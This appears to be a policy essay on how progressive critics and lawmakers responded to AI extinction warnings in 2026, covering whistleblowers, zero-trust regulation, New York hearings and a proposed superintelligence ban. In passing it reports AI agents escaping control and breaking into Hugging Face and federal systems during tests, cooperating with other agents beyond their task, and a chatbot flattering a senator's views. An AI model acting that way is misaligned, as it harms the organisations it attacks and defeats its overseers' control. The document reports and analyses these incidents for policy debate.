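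Poor security throughout the industry could account for many of these escapes, as Milanov's criticism would suggest. But Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports that researchers think better security wouldn't be enough to prevent similar incidents. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, says that AI developers had long expected something like this and that the best engineers still don't know how to prevent it. If she is right, critics have another reason to distrust the companies, because they kept building such systems anyway.

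### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months there. He had previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

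Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", a remark that Ball and many others repeated. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) also quotes the rest of the sentence, in which Hinton said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hubinger's figure is best understood as showing how worried a well-informed person is. Outsiders can't check it by recounting, as they could with the number of agents.

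Critics were scornful. Seymour wrote on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game", which was much blunter than his position in Jacobin. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) said that the people making such claims lacked the experience and credentials to do so, and that Coxon believed software could soon gain "full human-level awareness". But Coxon's widely quoted posts are about systems that could "hack anything" and acquire power and resources, which wouldn't require awareness.

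Ball and Bender raised a better objection, about whom the press treats as an expert. Ball found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such alarm when his claims were years old, and thought reporters too readily assumed that people who make a technology know best where it will lead. Bender complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In October Brian Merchant, by then journalist in residence at the AI Now Institute, wrote a piece headlined "The big tech defectors you're not hearing about". Someone who trains models may know a lot about what the models will be able to do next year but little about how governments, armies or power grids would respond.

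Coxon's resignation counts against the idea that he was helping to sell AI, since people promoting a product don't usually quit and accuse its maker of recklessness. He also left while the company was considering a very large stock-market listing, though this may have cost him less than it appears, because technology companies often make new employees wait a year for their first shares. His resignation is still decent evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people can give up good jobs over mistaken beliefs.

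Hubinger stayed, so he made no comparable sacrifice. He may think he can reduce the danger from inside, which is a common reason for working on safety at an AI company. Seymour would recognise this as reasoning that makes the work seem more important as the danger grows.

The publicity explanation fits Dario Amodei's response better than it fits either researcher's conduct. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and four days after the resignation he published an essay calling for slower progress. Samrat X and Sharma report that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it. The accusation against Anthropic had given its chief executive a chance to lead the industry. Amodei may well have been sincere, and Anthropic's later training delay had a cost.

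Critics could have made more use of Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI and shared their complaint that neither was acting responsibly. Bode came close to acknowledging this when he wrote that the whistleblowers weren't surprising anybody by revealing that technology companies were unethical. Critics could believe Coxon about how the companies behaved and still reject his forecast of what will happen to humanity.

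The public was already uneasy about AI before Coxon resigned. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 people in which 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The chart is dated 9 September, a day after Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't explain much of the result. Blue Rose is aligned with the Democrats, and critics have accused it of asking leading questions about AI.

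Franzen, who calls himself a progressive, doubts extinction for a different reason. He thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use friendlier AIs to fight back. The attack on Hugging Face is discouraging on both points. The agents' skill didn't make them respect the limits of their task, and they cooperated readily with other agents that were supposed to be working alone. Franzen's greater fear, that people will use AI to hurt one another, doesn't depend on either argument.

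### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before making the announcement. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies moved their own switch to those standards up to the first half of 2027.

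The statement named no algorithms and gave no methods. A suspicious reader could see it as another claim that a secret model has an astonishing power, made by two companies considering stock-market listings. The secrecy could also be an ordinary precaution, since publishing the methods could help criminals and spies before anyone had time to replace the weak algorithms.

This time an organisation with nothing to sell supported the claim. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Outside cryptographers can't yet examine the mathematics, so the public has to trust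 government agencies, which have secrets and interests of their own. But these agencies seem unlikely to disrupt their own networks just to raise two companies' share prices.

The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. They also have little bearing on extinction, because broken encryption would mainly expose people to theft, blackmail and surveillance, harms that AI-ethics researchers already worry about.

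### The "stochastic parrot" after the mathematics of 2026

Phillips describes Bender and Hanna as believing that AI is only elaborate autocomplete. For many critics, this premise makes warnings of extinction absurd, because a machine that could only imitate reasoning would struggle to plan even a simple crime, let alone human extinction.

On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. It proves that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that this can happen without any outside force, as Terence Tao described on his blog. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how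 prime numbers are distributed, was also found with AI that month. On 2 December Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, which a team of agents produced with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

A computer has checked that each step of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows logically from what came before, so nobody has to trust the company to accept the proof. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or who might profit from it. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents got an important idea from people who received too little credit, a familiar complaint about AI companies, though the agents would still have had to turn that idea into a complete proof.

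Text that merely sounded mathematical would almost never form a long proof without an error, because there are vastly more wrong arguments than right ones. A defender of the premise might reply that 10,000 parrots with a machine to reject their mistakes were bound to succeed by luck eventually, but the agents still had to produce steps worth checking and build on the ones that worked.

The parrot description has been only partly refuted. A proof can't settle whether language models understand what they produce, in the sense Bender means, because that is a philosophical question. But it was wrong to infer that a system trained to predict text can't reason its way to anything new.

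That failure doesn't make extinction likely. Mathematicians can say exactly what counts as success, and an agent can try thousands of approaches without anyone resisting or anything breaking. Taking power from people would mean acting on poor information, in a physical world where factories take years to build, against opponents who could cut off the electricity. It would also require AI systems to pursue power, or people to direct them to. Sceptics can still argue about these points, but they can't avoid the argument by saying that the technology is only autocomplete.

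More capable AI systems also make replacing workers and surveilling dissidents more effective, which gives both groups more to fear from the people who own the systems. Critics lose some reassurance about these harms, which they consider real. If AI were only a clumsy imitation of thought, employers would soon regret replacing people with it, and governments that used it for surveillance would often get useless results.

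## What these critics ask of lawmakers, and what they oppose

Critics who think AI is a clumsy imitation of thought and critics who fear that it works too well can want the same laws, because both think lawmakers shouldn't rely on the companies' word. In August 2023 the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), based a framework on this idea, called "Zero Trust AI Governance". The name comes from computer security, where a zero-trust network checks every user at every step, including people already inside the building. The framework had three principles: enforce existing laws at once, write simple rules that ban the worst practices, and make companies prove at each stage of a system's life that it isn't harmful. AI Now's Sarah Myers West said the evidence showed that "self-regulatory approaches don't work".

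### From distrust to a programme

If a law applies only to models that fail a danger test, a company that runs its own test partly decides whether the law applies. Laws that depend on a company's disclosures, or on its forecast of what its next model will do, have the same weakness. Someone who doesn't believe the companies will therefore prefer laws that depend on facts outsiders can observe, such as whether a shop scans its customers' faces, how much electricity a building uses, or whether somebody got hurt.

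*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) calls for "bright-line rules" against the most harmful uses of AI. Among the practices it opposes is surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to set a different price for each customer. An inspector enforcing a ban would only have to show that the company does this. If the law allowed it as long as the prices were fair, the company's statisticians could argue about fairness for years. Liability suits these critics' programme for a similar reason, since it depends on an injury, which the injured person can report.

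Brennan and colleagues also want to break up the largest technology companies, whose control of computing power, data and customers leaves smaller AI firms dependent on them. They were encouraged when the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, though the judge refused a few months later. They call worker organising "the clearest path" to protection from AI. Employees often see what software does in a workplace long before a regulator does, and they can refuse to work with it.

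Data centres are attractive targets because they are hard to hide and need land, water and permits from local governments. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action*, the strategy chapter of *Artificial Power*, cites Chile and the Netherlands, where local campaigns led to pauses in construction. Free-market groups also dislike the tax breaks for data centres, so the issue can unite people who agree on little else.

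For the same reason, critics distrust evaluations that companies run themselves, and expert bodies whose staff come from the companies or need their permission to examine a model. This distrust isn't absolute, since Brennan and colleagues thank someone from Britain's AI Security Institute for contributing to their report. Critics also distrust compute thresholds. These would spare products already on sale, as West had complained, and would miss software that wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud, which may need only an ordinary office computer.

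But distrust of AI companies is a weaker argument against compute thresholds than against capability tests. Outsiders can count chips and measure electricity more easily than they can find out what a model can do, so a compute threshold depends less on a company's honesty. It works fairly well for identifying the companies training the largest models, though poorly for identifying harmful welfare software.

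AI Now wants more than AI ethics with tougher penalties. The roadmap criticises both "technically framed bias" and existential risk as often remote from people's material lives. A company that removes the bias from its hiring software, for example, still decides who gets the job. AI Now is similarly suspicious of environmental promises. When a proposed AI pledge for the COP31 climate summit let signatories choose their own steps, the institute's Alli Finn said, "We can't trust them to grade their own homework," according to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page.

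| Measure | Usual position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on particular uses, such as surveillance pricing | Support | Inspectors don't need the company's tests |
| Enforcement of existing law | Support | It can start now |
| Liability | Support | It depends on an injury, not a forecast |
| Antitrust action | Support | Smaller companies have less power over later rules |
| Labour rights | Support | Workers can see how employers use AI |
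| Limits on data centres | Support | Local communities have some control over land and power |
| Federal pre-emption | Oppose | It could remove state protections without replacing them |
| Antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety | Oppose | Rivals could use them to form a cartel |
| Tests run by the companies | Oppose as a basis for regulation | Companies would judge their own products |
| Compute thresholds | Often oppose | They can miss harmful software already in use |
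| Outside validation and kill switches | Disputed | Much depends on who validates and what counts as passing |
| Published safety frameworks | Disputed | The law can enforce them, but companies write them |

### The New York City hearing

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council met as a Committee of the Whole, made up of all 51 members, for the first time since 2022, to hold a hearing on the dangers of AI. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic four weeks earlier. In *AI City Council Hearing* (2026), the New York City chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America (NYC-DSA) complained that the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, had called the hearing after a "media firestorm" over claims that AI "could kill us all". *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) mentions another reason for concern, a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations'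 systems, including those of several federal agencies.

Gioino (2026) reports in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* that the Council invited Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Sundar Pichai, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but none of them was expected to come. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent less senior people, and NYC-DSA said only Meta had done so without the threat of a subpoena. Musk's company, SpaceXAI, answered its subpoena but was unlikely to send anyone.

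Menin had introduced ten bills. The main one would forbid businesses to market, sell or deploy an AI system in the city unless a third party had validated it, and would require a "kill switch" operated by a human. Others would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies paid, let New Yorkers sue when weak safeguards allowed someone to misuse a system, and require city contractors to report safety incidents within 24 hours. Menin pointed out that the city regulates barber shops and nail salons but does very little to regulate AI.

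The socialists organised a rally and a campaign of testimony under the slogan "Listen to New Yorkers, Not Billionaires". DSA Tech Action Working Group's *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), a guide for people who wanted to testify, called Menin's bills "weak" and objected to giving chief executives "the spotlight on how to regulate their own technology". It put extinction in "the distant future", though Coxon had written of people in the industry who feared it by the end of the decade. The guide suggested talking about harms that New Yorkers already knew, including:

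- police and immigration agents' use of facial recognition and camera networks
- higher electricity bills
- surveillance pricing of groceries, flights and rent
- fake explicit images of women
- software that monitors workers or helps employers replace them
- the bombing of the school in Iran

NYC-DSA said the Council could protect people from "real harms, right now" by passing bills its members had already introduced, and called Menin's new bills vague. The guide listed subjects for testimony rather than bills, so the group's preferences are clearer than its plans for legislation.

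It is hard to call a bill "weak" if it would keep unvalidated products off the market. Paying whistleblowers and letting people sue also fit a policy of zero trust. "Vague" is a better criticism. If AI companies can choose and pay their validators, the validators will have a reason to be lenient. A kill switch also wouldn't help a tenant rejected by a landlord's software, because the software is working as the landlord wants.

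The New York AI Act, a state bill that does address the tenant's problem, also relies on outside checks. EPIC (2026) testified for it in January. Companies using AI for important decisions about housing, jobs or health care would have to tell people beforehand and let them opt out or appeal. Developers and users of these systems would also need regular independent audits. The bill's sponsor, state senator Kristen Gonzalez, is a democratic socialist who supports audits, so the disagreement over Menin's bills is partly about which harms an auditor should look for.

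The company representatives were among 106 speakers at the hearing, which lasted just over ten hours, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). A panel of whistleblowers spoke first, and Aashna Agarwal testified for the AI Now Institute. The institute had been trying to move such discussions towards harm that AI companies already cause, and its senior director, Kate Brennan, did the same in a New York Times roundtable later that month.

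EPIC's Mayu Tobin-Miyaji also testified. In its account of the hearing, EPIC stressed that none of the four companies' representatives could say how likely a catastrophe was or confirm that their company had liability insurance for one. Their failure to give an estimate is forgivable, since Hinton had said that nobody knew how to make a sensible one. The point about insurance is more useful to lawmakers, who could require coverage without trusting anyone's forecast. An insurer would then have its own money at stake when it examined a company's precautions. It might also refuse to sell a policy at any price, which would in effect stop the company from operating.

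New York City's public advocate, Jumaane Williams, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist most strongly. According to a press release from the NYC Public Advocate (2026), the implication is that lawmakers should aim for that guardrail. This is zero trust in its simplest form, but companies can also resist a rule because it is badly designed. Williams raised both kinds of danger. He described a conversation with Claude about how far an AI might go to preserve itself, and compared the companies' idea of progress to that of J. Marion Sims, the nineteenth-century surgeon who experimented on enslaved women.

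### The People's AI Assembly and data centres

Two weeks later, on 19 October, AI Now and the progressive media organisation More Perfect Union held the People's AI Assembly at Webster Hall, a concert venue in Manhattan. *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a queue around the block that included students, worried parents and some employees of AI companies. The evening began with a video of technology executives, and the audience booed Musk loudest. The speakers included the writers Naomi Klein, Karen Hao and Arundhati Roy.

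Zohran Mamdani, New York City's mayor and a democratic socialist, said he would ask Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which the state legislature had passed earlier in the year. Hochul had already issued an executive order pausing new data centres that would use more than 50 megawatts of power until the state finished a review. The bill would lower the limit to 20 megawatts and require data centres using more than 5 megawatts to meet labour and renewable-energy standards. Supporters also wanted a law because a future governor could cancel an executive order.

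Other campaigners attacked the review. readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026) lists the Albany-area chapter of the Democratic Socialists among the groups planning a protest on 28 October. The groups complained that the review would cover the electricity grid but not household bills, air pollution, water or noise. Action Network's *Governor Hochul & PSC* adds that the proposed terms ruled out extending the moratorium or blocking data centres altogether, which would limit the review before it had gathered evidence.

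A limit in megawatts is also a crude limit on computing power, since the largest AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts or more. Critics who reject compute thresholds as a tool of the AI companies have therefore adopted a similar limit for other reasons. New York's version alone can't do much to slow the development of frontier models, because companies can build in other states.

Mamdani doesn't fall neatly on either side of the argument over present and future harms. *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad* (Edwards, 2026) reported in September that Mamdani found the warnings about AI "incredibly alarming", though he was vague about what the city could do. By October, his administration had banned AI chatbots in schools up to the eighth grade for a year and limited their use in high schools to pilot programmes and lessons in critical thinking. He blamed Washington for a "complete abdication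 of federal law" and thought talk of an arms race with China had pushed human concerns aside.

Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies in her speech. The companies say they need one to coordinate on safety and slow down together. Khan replied that they don't need an exemption to stop their products from hacking governments. She is plainly right about precautions a company can take alone. An agreement between rivals to slow down is a harder case, because it resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict production, and Anthropic had argued in February that one company pausing alone achieves little. A government could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every company. This wouldn't require an exemption or the companies' goodwill, so it should suit Khan better than a private agreement.

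### State laws and federal pre-emption

People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction both need states to be free to legislate, because Congress has passed so little. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. More than 100 organisations, including the Southern Poverty Law Center, the Economic Policy Institute and a union of workers at Google's parent company, signed a letter against the House's version. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it in a separate letter. Dario Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

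Later that month more than 90 organisations, including labour unions and environmental-justice groups, launched a "People's AI Action Plan" to compete with the Trump administration's plan. They called the administration's approach "a massive handout to the tech industry", according to *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation* from the AI Now Institute, which helped to organise their statement.

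President Trump then set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Its first target was Colorado, which had passed a law against discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. Gioino writes that Colorado gutted the law five weeks after the suit. Colorado was the first state to give way, and its law protected people from a present harm. That gives AI-ethics groups a strong reason to keep working with AI-safety groups against pre-emption, even if they think those groups' fears are fantasy.

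Members of the alliance find it harder to agree on what a state law should contain. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Companies write the frameworks, so a strict believer in zero trust would see another case of self-regulation. But the laws add fines and cover models already on sale.

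Some progressive groups supported SB 53. The Economic Security Project's California arm sponsored it along with two groups concerned with frontier risk. Teri Olle of the project had also contributed to *Artificial Power*. The law protects whistleblowers and requires planning for a public computing cluster, which makes it easier to support for people who care most about corporate power. Its predecessor, SB 1047, had split these groups.

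The history of the RAISE Act gives more support to the critics' suspicions. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with Hochul relies mainly on publication and reporting. By September 2026 Hochul was suggesting that the state might consider "AI kill switches". Clark (2026), in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*, reported that a new bill would build on the safeguards due in January.

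In Washington, Hashim and colleagues described three federal proposals in December, none of which would override stronger state laws. This removes the objection that had united the two camps in 2025, but the proposals differ in how far they depend on trusting the companies:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards, so it offers the least to people who distrust the companies.
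- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. This is close to AI Now's principle that companies should have to prove their systems aren't harmful.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models did unintended harm to third parties. Liability fits the critics' programme well. The evaluators would reduce reliance on companies' own tests, but people who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its outlook.

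The Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence altogether, is more divisive among progressives.

### Restraining a model before its release

Rules about present harms mostly apply when someone uses AI on the public, which may be too late to prevent the worst accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and most ran on an unreleased model. No union contract, ban on surveillance pricing or right to appeal decisions made by a landlord's software would have prevented that. Laws against hacking applied only after the agents had broken in.

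Liability deters companies from causing damage they can pay for. A company worth $500 billion has no more to lose from causing $5 trillion of damage than from causing $500 billion, because either would bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue.

Antitrust action might increase the danger. Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, and breaking up the largest technology companies could leave more firms racing to build the same systems. Brennan and colleagues would answer that a few rich companies drive the race, because the others depend on their money and computing power. The outcome would depend largely on whether the smaller companies could still afford to train frontier models.

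Critics answer the wider objection well by arguing that holding companies accountable now builds the power to restrain them later. A government that can't stop a supermarket from using an algorithm to overcharge people is unlikely to stop one of the world's richest companies from training a model. Enforcing ordinary laws gives officials experience and legal precedents, and lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents. Campaigns over jobs and electricity bills also bring in voters who would never attend a meeting about misaligned AI. Colorado is an example of what can happen to a law without enough political support.

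This account is convincing about how governments get power but less so about how quickly they can get it. Unions and enforcement agencies take years to build, and some people inside the AI companies think only a few years are left. An agency also wouldn't learn how to test a hacking agent by policing prices.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act won't fully solve the problem, since both let a developer publish a framework and then release a model without anyone's permission. Menin's main bill wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack either, because it applies to marketing, selling and deploying AI, not to private testing. AI Now's demand for proof of safety at every stage could cover a model in testing if the law counted training and testing as stages. Judging that proof would still require publicly paid experts who understand frontier models and have the right to enter a laboratory without the company's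 permission.

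## The dispute among progressives over banning superintelligence

In September 2026, two leading progressives in Congress proposed a federal department to monitor AI models at every stage, including before release. Bernie Sanders is an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar is a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They distrust AI companies much as Timnit Gebru does, but they also believe that AI could wipe out humanity. Their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, divided people who shared their distrust of the companies, so it is a useful test of whether that distrust requires dismissing the risk of extinction.

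### What the bill would do

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the term to any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also applies the term to any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

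The ban also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Work on other advanced systems would stop temporarily. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and its approval before each release. Leading models had passed this threshold by 2024, although critics complain that compute thresholds spare products already on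 sale.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar warn about extinction and also attack the people who give that warning. Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Sanders said that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The release lists promises by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to halt development if their safeguards fell behind, and says that none had taken meaningful steps to back them up. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

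Sanders treats the executives' warnings as admissions. If they acknowledge that they are losing control of the technology, he argues, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. Seymour and Bender consider the same statements marketing. Sanders trusts executives selectively, believing them when they say AI is dangerous but not when they promise to keep it safe. People often judge witnesses this way because few people lie to their own disadvantage, but these warnings may benefit the companies by attracting investors. His case is stronger when it relies on the attack on Hugging Face, which outsiders investigated.

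### The bill's prospects and Casar's narrower plan

The bill hasn't become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump could veto it. The week the bill was introduced, he told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

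Progressives in Congress still regard the ban as a top priority for themselves and for potential presidential candidates, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). Some also want a more limited ban. On 29 September, Representative Ro Khanna of California announced plans for legislation that would include a temporary ban on "recursive AI" (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, 2026). Recursive AI is AI that designs and builds better AI, which might then improve its own successors.

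Casar took up the same idea in November. The day before he called for a ban in a post on X, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that Casar told an interviewer a "skinny bill" on self-improving AI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. A narrower bill would avoid the argument over what counts as superintelligence, but it would have to distinguish AI that improves itself from AI that helps an engineer write code, now a routine use of AI at these companies.

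### Sanders's critics on the left

Some people on the left had been criticising Sanders since well before the bill. In December 2025 he warned in The Guardian about AI's danger to civilisation, and Muldowney (2025) accused him of "platforming boosterism" in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*. In spring 2026 he hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", whose speakers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Bender and Hanna (2026) described the panel as the latest step in "Bernie's descent into doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast.

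Their guest was Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University. *Engineering Dystopia*, a later interview with her on Let's Talk About Sects, a podcast about cults, summarises her wider argument. She thinks some peculiar beliefs common in the AI industry are central to a political project to dismantle liberal democracy, and she wants to contest the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. If she is right, a senator who warns about superintelligence may give those beliefs more authority even while he attacks the companies. But Sanders also rejects the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, since there would be little point in banning something nobody could prevent.

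In mid-September Sanders attended an AI conference with Republicans including Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. That week Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, complained of "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" and of policymakers "who should know better" falling for Big Tech's narrative. Progressives have obvious reasons to avoid making Bannon more respectable, but he and Sanders also both oppose data centres (Walker 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*), and AI Now's own strategy treats support from across the political spectrum on that issue as an advantage. The objection to Bannon as an ally therefore probably has a good deal to do with the purpose of this particular alliance.

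Disconnect's *Bernie Sanders has AI policy all wrong*, which The Nation (2026) also published in July, makes a fuller case. It discusses a nine-minute video in which Sanders asks Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about privacy, democracy and whether it would back his proposed moratorium on data centres. Claude agreed with the views his questions implied. The essay says this shows that Sanders doesn't understand AI well enough, and it is right that a chatbot's agreement is poor evidence for a policy.

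The essay mainly objects that Sanders bases his policies on the companies' exaggerated claims. He has called AI almost certainly the most transformational technology in history, while the essay agrees with the author Ted Chiang that it is "autocomplete on steroids". The essay prefers Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who has warned about a financial bubble and chatbots' effects on mental health, and has worked to help victims of deepfakes. The mathematical results of the following autumn make Chiang's description a weak basis for the essay's argument, but the harms that concern Ocasio-Cortez are real whether or not AI can reason.

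Talk of AI's enormous power can also hurt workers directly. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* argues that companies use the threat of replacement to make employees accept lower pay and more intensive work. On this account, a politician who repeats predictions of mass job loss makes an employer's bluff more convincing. This is a good objection to careless statements about jobs but a weak one to warnings of extinction, which don't help employers negotiate wages.

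Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's disagreement need not stop them from supporting some of the same laws. In March 2026 they jointly proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office, quotes Sanders on the economy, democracy and "the future of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez spoke about immigration agents' surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

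Disconnect acknowledges that Sanders had been the first member of Congress to demand such a moratorium. In June he also proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies. His concern about extinction evidently hasn't made him forget about electricity bills or who gets the money from AI, though one senator's example can't settle whether extinction warnings are a distraction.

### Left-wing defences of taking the danger seriously

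Leigh Phillips answered the critics in Jacobin, which also published Seymour's article. Phillips grants that they have reasons for suspicion. Silicon Valley had already oversold cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, and earlier predictions of doom included tiny black holes from the Large Hadron Collider. But as in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf," false alarms don't rule out a real danger, and they make people slower to respond to one. Phillips therefore wants critics to examine the evidence for each new warning instead of dismissing it as criti-hype.

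Phillips's list of failed predictions includes the fear that the Y2K bug would break computers at the start of 2000. Programmers spent years repairing software beforehand, which may have prevented some of the damage, so the warning wasn't necessarily a false alarm.

The fable is a good answer to anyone who infers from the companies' motives, or from old exaggerations, that there is no danger, but it can't show that the danger is real this time. For evidence of that, Phillips cites people with no product to sell, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. But Bailey warned about risks to banks rather than extinction. His warning supports Phillips's more modest claim that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics admit, even if it doesn't kill everyone.

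Phillips also cites Britain's AI Security Institute, saying it has shifted from ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. Phillips sees this as a public body responding to evidence, but a critic could see it as what the distraction argument predicts, since an agency that once examined present harms now concentrates on other things.

*If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, an article in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, takes a position that doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. It says AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why "ruthless private companies" have such power over the future. A drug company that said its pill had a 10% chance of killing everyone would not get permission to sell it, even if the regulator thought the estimate was silly. Critics who regard the warnings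 as advertising could accept this reasoning too, because a company that issued such warnings would be barred from selling its product.

Writing the principle into law in that form would be a mistake, because a company could escape the ban by saying its product was harmless. Executives who kept quiet about danger would have an advantage over those who admitted it. Sanders and Casar avoid this problem by basing their ban on what a system can do, whatever its maker believes.

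### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Unions and progressive groups joined existential-risk organisations in a broader appeal six months before the bill. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. The labour signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the country's largest union federation. Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen and Common Cause also signed. Other signatories include the existential-risk campaigners Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, and conservative groups such as the Institute for Family Studies.

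By signing the declaration, substantial parts of the labour movement and the progressive left showed that they were willing to appear beside the groups Bender and Hanna ridicule. Two of the signatories, the Economic Security Project and the Tech Oversight Project, are established critics of corporate power in technology. The signatures don't show that the unions expect extinction. A teachers' union can support human control because it doesn't want software to replace teachers, while Pause AI fears that machines will take over the world. Signing a declaration is also a much smaller commitment for an organisation than campaigning for a particular law.

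This agreement didn't extend to the ban. The Alliance for Secure AI had signed the declaration, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar bill and asked for "a more measured approach". He had previously called for an enforceable deal with China.

### Objections from outside the left

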